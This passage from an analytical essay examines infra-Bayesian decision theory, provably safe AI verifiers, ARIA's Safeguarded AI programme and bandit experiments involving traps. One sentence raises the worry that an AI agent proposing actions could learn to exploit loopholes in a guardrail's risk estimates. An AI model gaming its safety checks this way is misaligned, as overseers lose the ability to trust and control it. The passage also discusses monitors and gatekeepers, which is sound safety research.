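In the notation of partial hypotheses, the verifier approves a plan *a* only if

max over *P* in *M*(*a*) of *P*(harm) ≤ *r*

where *r* is the acceptable risk. If *M* is true, *M*(*a*) contains the distribution that the world actually follows, so the real risk is also at most *r*. That is the whole proof. It involves no regret and no learning period, so it covers the first plan as well as the millionth, and a trap is just another kind of harm.

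A delivery robot, for example, needs 1.5 seconds to cross a corridor. Its model allows people to walk in any direction and turn at any time, but never to move faster than 2 metres per second. Under this model, nobody more than 3 metres away can reach the robot during the crossing, so the robot crosses only when its sensor detects nobody within 3 metres. If the sensor misses a nearby person at most 1 percent of the time, the risk of a collision is at most 1 percent per crossing. The verifier can prove this bound without predicting where anyone will go. But if somebody runs at 4 metres per second, the model is false and the proof doesn't cover that crossing.

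The verifier and the maximin agent both use a worst case, but the agent always picks something, even if its best guarantee is terrible, while the verifier can reject every plan. With the vacuous hypothesis, for example, the verifier rejects every plan that could conceivably do harm.

### Small errors over long plans

A model that is slightly wrong at every step can be badly wrong about a long plan. Suppose that at each of *n* steps the real distribution is within total variation distance ε of one that the model allows. We can then imagine the real world running alongside a world that the model allows, so that the two diverge with probability at most ε at each step. They stay identical throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. Harm happens in the real world only if it also happens in the allowed world or if the two have diverged, so

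real risk ≤ verified risk + 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ verified risk + *n*ε

This assumes that the model lets nature make a new choice at every step. Dalrymple and colleagues give the factor (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> for the simple case where the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step.

If the verifier has proved a risk of at most 0.01 for a plan with 1,000 steps, and ε is 0.0001, the errors can add as much as 0.1 to the risk. The real risk may then be as high as 0.11, eleven times the verified bound. The table shows how much various errors can add.

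| Error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

If a proof puts the risk of a 1,000-step plan at 0.01, the model's error must therefore be at most about 0.00001 per step to keep the real risk below 0.02. Testing for such small errors takes a lot of data. To show with 95 percent confidence that some failure happens less than once in 100,000 steps, testers need about 300,000 independent steps without one. The result holds only under the test conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles safely before other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

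The error also has to be small in the situations that the chosen plan leads to, which may be unusual. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, and the model is right about all except one, a dangerous shortcut that it classifies as safe. If the shortcut looks like the fastest plan, the planner picks it, and the verifier approves it because it uses the same model, even though that model is right about 99.9 percent of the plans. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar worry about their guardrail, that the agent proposing actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimates.

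### How to tell whether the model is true

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects that matter for the specification and, if feasible, to overestimate the range of possibilities. They rank ways of building models by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. A black-box simulator trained on data is near the bottom. Machine-learned causal models that people have tested against scientific models rank higher, followed by causal models that experts have fully audited, and then by models formally proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The top option uses no model because the proof covers every possible world, which corresponds to the vacuous hypothesis.

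They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells, which no one can derive from physical laws alone. They suggest inferring such facts from data and using both probabilities and Knightian uncertainty to stay cautious about them.

An obvious objection is that the world may be too complex for a sufficiently accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies:

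- A model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee will then be weaker when the model is less reliable.
- The most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complicated plans reliably. If an AI can do that, sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong. A world model makes them explicit.

The first reply works for errors that the stated uncertainty covers, but somebody has to know how wide to make that uncertainty, as with the credal sets for hidden variables. The second is less convincing, because an agent can carry out a plan reliably by noticing and correcting mistakes along the way, without a model that predicts the whole plan in advance. A model inside such an agent might also be impossible for humans to audit. The third is right, and explicit assumptions are a real advantage over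 methods that leave them hidden. But people can easily forget the assumptions behind a proof, and an explicit assumption may still be false.

Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors anywhere from the sensors to the planner can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates its model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic. It cites research in which systems learned world models with a measurable error, and it proposes agents that keep refining a model and verifying against it. Measurements of that error could supply the ε in the bound above, at least for situations similar to those in which the error was measured.

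Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that check the model's assumptions during operation and switch to a backup system if one fails. Monitoring works best when the assumption is a hard limit. One person running at 4 metres per second refutes the robot's model at once, and the robot may still have time to stop. A claim about probabilities, such as that the sensor misses at most 1 percent of people, can take many crossings to refute, and some of those may end in collisions. A monitor also needs a sensor that covers what the assumption describes, so it can't detect somebody in the basement if nobody thought to put a sensor there.

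### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple pursued this design as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan from early 2024 was to show that AI could do economically useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI systems should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

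The programme has since dropped its machine-learning track. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple now thought that many of the abilities the track was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million for that track has gone to tools for modelling and verification instead. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Dalrymple has become a technical advisor. In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quoted Dalrymple as saying that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure".

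The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, a sensible place to start because a world model for software can be far more complete than one for a hospital or a street. It consists mainly of the program, its possible inputs and what an attacker can do. Ammann cites the formally verified operating-system kernel seL4, which withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But structural errors occur here too. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

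Ammann still wants to extend the tools to physical systems such as power grids and medical devices, using a framework that includes Knightian uncertainty. As AI finds more of the proofs, she expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and she wants tools that help people audit them. For scientific models with uncertain causal structure, she suggests verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness.

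By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed the programme's budget as £59 million and Kosoy's project in it, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", as closed. The same month, BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported new government funding (in Canadian dollars) for Bengio's non-profit, which is building an AI system to monitor other AI systems and provide guardrails for them.

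## The cost of worst-case reasoning

The usual remedy for structure that nobody has modelled, such as the hidden valve or the people in the robot's corridor, has been to widen the credal sets. Critics of infra-Bayesianism argue that once the sets are wide enough to cover unknown structure, every action has a catastrophic worst case, and the maximin rule only picks the least catastrophic option. They conclude that the agent is either paralysed or, if its sets are narrow, unprotected. Critics raise the same objection to plans for guaranteed safe AI. They argue that no action has a low risk of harm whatever the world is like, so a system that looks for one will never act.

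The first premise holds when nobody can limit the size of the hidden effect, as with the valve. The second is only partly right, because an agent can still rank actions that all look bad. Suppose plan A succeeds with probability 0.8 and plan B with probability 0.6, and a designer widens both credal sets by the same total variation distance. Plan A still has the higher worst-case probability of success, unless the distance is large enough to reduce both to zero.

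| Widening | Guarantee of A | Guarantee of B | Maximin agent | Verifier that requires 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Chooses A | Approves both |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Chooses A | Approves A |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Chooses A | Rejects both |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | Has no preference | Rejects both |

The agent keeps choosing A until both guarantees reach zero, while the verifier rejects everything once the widening exceeds 0.3. Paralysis is therefore mainly a problem for verifiers, though it also affects agents that follow *maximality*, a rule that prefers one action to another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. If the errors in the two plans are independent, maximality stops favouring A at a widening of 0.1, because A and B might then both succeed with probability 0.7.

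In practice, designers can give familiar actions narrower sets of probability distributions, so a maximin agent tends to stick to what people already do, as in the hospital example. It still acts, but it can miss large gains from unfamiliar actions.

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft of the plan that became Safeguarded AI, proposed a world model made of credal sets. One commenter summarized the main hope behind it. The sets should keep enough ordinary probability for workable plans to exist, and enough worst-case reasoning to catch a plan with hidden harmful effects. Heat is an example of where probabilities should stay. All the air in a room could in principle gather in one half and suffocate the people in the other. Even for 100 molecules the probability of this is about 10<sup>−30</sup>, but a verifier with Knightian uncertainty about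 molecular motion would have to reject every plan that leaves people in a room.

The commenter thought that much of the difficulty lay in finding such sets, and that if they exist, a toy example should be able to show it. By the commenter's account, davidad agreed and intended to produce one. davidad also expected that if any of the plan's main assumptions failed, this would become clear before deployment, so the plan would flop rather than cause a catastrophe. That is plausible if the sets are too wide, because the verifier then approves nothing. If they are too narrow, the verifier approves plans based on a false model, and people may not notice the error until something goes wrong.

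### Using narrow hypotheses while they hold

Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that a learner doesn't have to act on its widest hypothesis. For example, suppose an agent can bet one dollar at even odds that the next bit in a sequence is 1. A wide hypothesis places no constraint on the bits, and an agent with only that hypothesis never bets. Under a narrower hypothesis, each bit is 1 with probability at least 0.6, whatever the earlier bits were.

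An agent with both hypotheses can start betting and stop for good if it ever falls 20 dollars behind. If the narrow hypothesis is true, the agent gains at least 20 cents per bet on average, and the probability that it ever stops is at most (2/3)<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.03 percent. Otherwise, it loses at most 20 dollars. Similarly, an agent can learn that strokes are rare and plan for next year, even though a person could have a stroke within seconds. The agent assumes the worst only where none of the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out limits how bad the outcome can be.

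This reply answers the charge of paralysis but gives up some protection. While the agent is betting, it is exposed to the behaviour that the wide hypothesis allowed for. Losing 20 dollars to find out is tolerable, but a first mistake that kills somebody isn't. The reply also doesn't help a verifier that has to judge a plan before anyone tries it.

### A meteor through the ceiling

Defenders instead propose giving remote disasters ordinary probabilities. Suppose an agent is playing a bandit game, and a meteor might come through the ceiling at any moment. If the meteor would make every action equally worthless, it doesn't affect the agent's choice, just as the vacuous hypothesis in a mixture doesn't. The problem is harder if some actions would keep a little value.

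| | No meteor | Meteor |
|---|---|---|
| Play all day | 1 | 0 |
| Play, but phone your parents first | 0.999 | 0.05 |
| Spend the day saying goodbye | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, the agent compares plans by their worst cases and spends the day saying goodbye. Suppose it instead assigns 95 percent probability to the hypothesis that the day will be normal and 5 percent to one that allows anything, including the meteor. Playing all day is then worth 0.95, playing after a phone call 0.952, and saying goodbye 0.48, so the agent makes the call and then plays. A disaster with a small probability can still justify a small precaution, but it no longer determines the whole plan.

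The drawback is that the decision depends on a probability that somebody has to supply. The agent makes the call only if that probability is above about 2 percent, so it calls at 5 percent but not at 1 percent. Knightian uncertainty was supposed to let the designer avoid choosing such numbers when there is no good basis for them.

The problem gets worse if disasters depend on what the agent does. One hypothesis might be that everything is lost unless the agent presses a red button, and another that everything is lost unless it presses a blue one. If it can press only one and nothing else distinguishes them, it presses the button whose hypothesis has the higher prior probability, as a Bayesian agent would. Mixing hypotheses therefore removes the paralysis by bringing back the Bayesian's dependence on a prior, although only for the choice between hypotheses, not for what happens inside each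 one.

### Belief or risk aversion

Another objection is that worst-case reasoning confuses belief with risk aversion. A belief should describe the world, while risk aversion is an attitude towards gambles, yet in the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism one can stand in for the other. The lower expectation is a concave function of the reward, which means that an even mixture of two reward functions is worth at least the average of their separate values. Conversely, Legendre–Fenchel duality turns any concave valuation that satisfies some mild conditions into a set of distributions with scales and offsets. Someone could therefore derive such a set from an agent's dislike of losses and call it a belief, even though no fact about the world went into it.

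Suppose an agent has 50 dollars and can bet any part of it at even odds on whether a bit is 1. Its set consists of two certainties and their mixtures. One is that the bit is 0, with a scale of 3, and the other is that the bit is 1, with a scale of 1. If the agent bets *x* dollars on 1, the two values are

3 × (50 − *x*) and 50 + *x*

The smaller of them is highest at *x* = 25, where both are 75, so the agent bets half its money. With a plain credal set and a reward equal to its final amount of money, an agent never needs to bet only part of its money, because either betting everything or betting nothing is always optimal. The partial bet looks like ordinary risk aversion, and it is hard to see what fact about the bit the scale of 3 could represent.

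Defenders have a clear answer for a plain credal set, since the set is a claim about the world that is either true or false. A set with scales is a graded claim, and its guarantee varies with the true distribution. In the example, the agent's expected money is at least 75 dollars divided by the total scale of the mixture that matches the true distribution.

| True probability that the bit is 1 | Total scale | Guaranteed expected money |
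|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 50 |
| 0 | 3 | 25 |

So the set does have a meaning in terms of the world, but this doesn't explain why an agent should follow the maximin rule. Two agents with the same credal set could act differently if one maximizes its worst case and the other minimizes its largest possible shortfall. Defenders justify the maximin rule by its guarantee, which holds whenever the hypothesis is true, whereas planning for the best case guarantees nothing. This is a good reason for a designer who wants guarantees, but that part of the objection still stands because it doesn't show that everyone with incomplete knowledge ought to reason this way.

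### A bandit that teaches nothing

Aryal and colleagues measured some of these losses in small experiments. On four ordinary bandits, where their infra-Bayesian agent had a single distribution and no Knightian uncertainty, its results exactly matched a Bayesian agent's. Any performance lost to caution therefore comes from using sets of distributions, not from the rest of the method.

In the next experiment, the agent chooses between two arms. The first gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities within these ranges on every round. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls the second arm. Even if the first arm keeps giving more reward, the agent never switches, because the mechanism might keep that arm's probability high only until the agent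 switches to it.

The agent's regret against the better arm is at most 0.3 per round, when the two arms' probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that always pulls the first arm can have a regret of 0.5 per round, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were certain of one corner of the allowed region, and an agent certain of the wrong corner pulls the first arm. But as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would also choose the second arm, since its average probability is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the first. The experiment therefore shows that the maximin rule can do without a prior, but not that it has an advantage over a Bayesian with a sensible one.

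The experiment also illustrates the reply about narrower hypotheses. The agent has only one hypothesis, and if the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4 for 1,000 rounds, it earns about 400 instead of 700. If its class also contained the hypothesis that the first arm always pays with a probability of at least 0.6, it would have to earn nearly 600 to keep its regret against that hypothesis low, so it would have a reason to try the first arm.

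### A bandit with a trap

The last experiment does involve learning, because the agent doesn't know which of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In a safe world, these are the only rewards. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm can also cause a catastrophe with a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets correspond to runs of 100 rounds and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per pull, so each pull of that arm in a risky world adds 9.6 to the expected regret.

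The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky, and an ordinary prior about which arm is better. The Bayesian agents have a prior for both questions. Some are greedy, meaning they always take the action with the highest expected reward. Others use *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. The table gives the median regret and, in parentheses, the catastrophe rate.

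| Agent | 99 percent of worlds risky | 1 percent of worlds risky |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 (4%) | 39.6 (0%) |
| Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99 percent for risky | 9.6 (4%) | Not tested |
| Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1 percent for risky | 609.6 (65%) | 0.4 (1.5%) |
| Thompson sampling, prior of 99 percent | 28.8 (7.5%) | Not tested |
| Thompson sampling, prior of 1 percent | 595.2 (64.5%) | 1.6 (1.5%) |

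The infra-Bayesian agent learns to avoid whichever arm gives high rewards, because in a risky world that arm is the trap. Where most worlds are risky, it pulls the trapped arm only once in the median run. The Bayesian with the wrong prior keeps pulling the trapped arm, probably until the first catastrophe proves that the world is risky. An agent that pulled it in all 100 rounds would have a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, which is close to the rate in the table.

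In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 99 times that of the greedy Bayesian. The infra-Bayesian agent pulls the worse arm on 99 of 100 rounds and collects about 30 successes where 70 were available. More evidence would not help much. Suppose the agent knew which arm was better and saw records of 1,000 harmless pulls of that arm. A risky world would produce such records about once in 23,000 tries. Before seeing the records, the agent can compare two plans by their expected reward per round.

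| Plan | Safe world | Risky world |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull the worse arm | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pull the better arm if all the records are harmless | 0.7 | 0.2996 |

The maximin rule selects the first plan, which gives up 0.4 per round in the safe world to avoid an expected loss of 0.0004 in the risky one. Because infra-Bayesian updating preserves the original plan, the agent sticks to it after seeing the records. This is the clearest example of what critics object to. An agent with an ordinary prior over the two worlds as separate hypotheses would use the better arm after seeing such records.

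The comparison also favors the infra-Bayesian agent more than it may seem. If a Bayesian gives the risky world a probability of *q*, the higher-reward arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10*q* per pull, which is below 0.3 once *q* exceeds 4 percent. A greedy Bayesian that considered both kinds of world equally likely would therefore also have avoided the trap, giving up the same amount of reward in safe worlds. The 65 percent catastrophe rate occurred only because the Bayesian's prior almost ruled out the danger.

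Every agent had the risky world among its hypotheses. The Bayesian agent with the worst result had the right description of the trap but gave it too little weight. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a wrong prior, not of a missing variable or a wrong causal relation. Aryal and colleagues describe their program as a proof of concept for small problems without a changing state, and they report no experiment in which the agent's hypotheses leave out something that matters.

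### How to test a structural error

A test of structural error should be one that the Bayesian agent fails whatever its prior. A small change to the trap bandit could produce such a test. Suppose a machine has two modes, and the agents know that A succeeds 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. B is always harmless. A is harmless at first, but a hidden part wears out after 10,000 uses of A, and each later use of A has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. The agents, whose hypotheses don't include wear, receive the records of those first 10,000 uses, all harmless, and then run the machine for 1,000 rounds.

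A Bayesian that considers only constant risks, either zero or 1 percent, now favours zero by a factor of about 10<sup>43</sup>. With almost any prior, it uses A. It has its first catastrophe after about 100 rounds on average, concludes that A was risky all along and switches to B.

An infra-Bayesian agent's choice depends on the range it allows for the risk of A. With an upper limit of *w*, the guarantee of A is 0.7 − 1,000*w*, so the agent uses A only if *w* is below 0.04 percent. A designer who knew from engineering tests that the risk could reach 1 percent would set *w* at that value, and the agent would always use B. A designer who relied on the records, which show 10,000 uses without an accident, would probably set *w* at the usual 95 percent confidence limit of 0.03 percent, and the agent would use A. If this range were its only hypothesis, the agent would keep using A after the first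 catastrophe and would average about ten catastrophes in 1,000 rounds. This is worse than the Bayesian's result, so the test would have to include agents that can drop a false hypothesis.

The person who sets the ranges must therefore not know about the wear. Otherwise the experiment measures only how well someone can fit a credal set to a danger they already know about. One team could build the machines, and another could design the agents from the records and whatever an engineer would ordinarily know. Some machines should never wear out, because otherwise the most timid agent would win every time. On those machines, an agent that always uses B earns 0.3 per round instead of 0.7. Comparing the agents with a Bayesian whose hypotheses include wear would show how much of the loss comes from leaving wear out. The results should list catastrophes and ordinary reward separately and show how both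 change over time, since an early surplus can hide a later collapse.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak". It describes a learner that does well in every environment in its class but fails badly in a simple one outside it. The learner's hypotheses are all bandits, and one of its two actions is always worse than the other. It takes the worse action for as long as its observations alternate between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the better one. In any bandit the pattern soon breaks, so the learner has almost no regret. If the observations alternate forever, the learner never takes the better action.

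Another example in the post involves a wrong causal relation. The observations spell out a promise in Morse code that if the agent keeps taking an action that reduces its reward until a certain round, a long run of rewards will follow. The rewards don't come, and the next message contains an apology and a new promise. The agent's actions have no effect on what it observes, but for some priors even the optimal Bayesian policy complies for a substantial part of the agent's life. An infra-Bayesian agent facing the same messages could have a partial hypothesis that limits the effect of its actions, or one that wrongly sets a high minimum for the promised reward.
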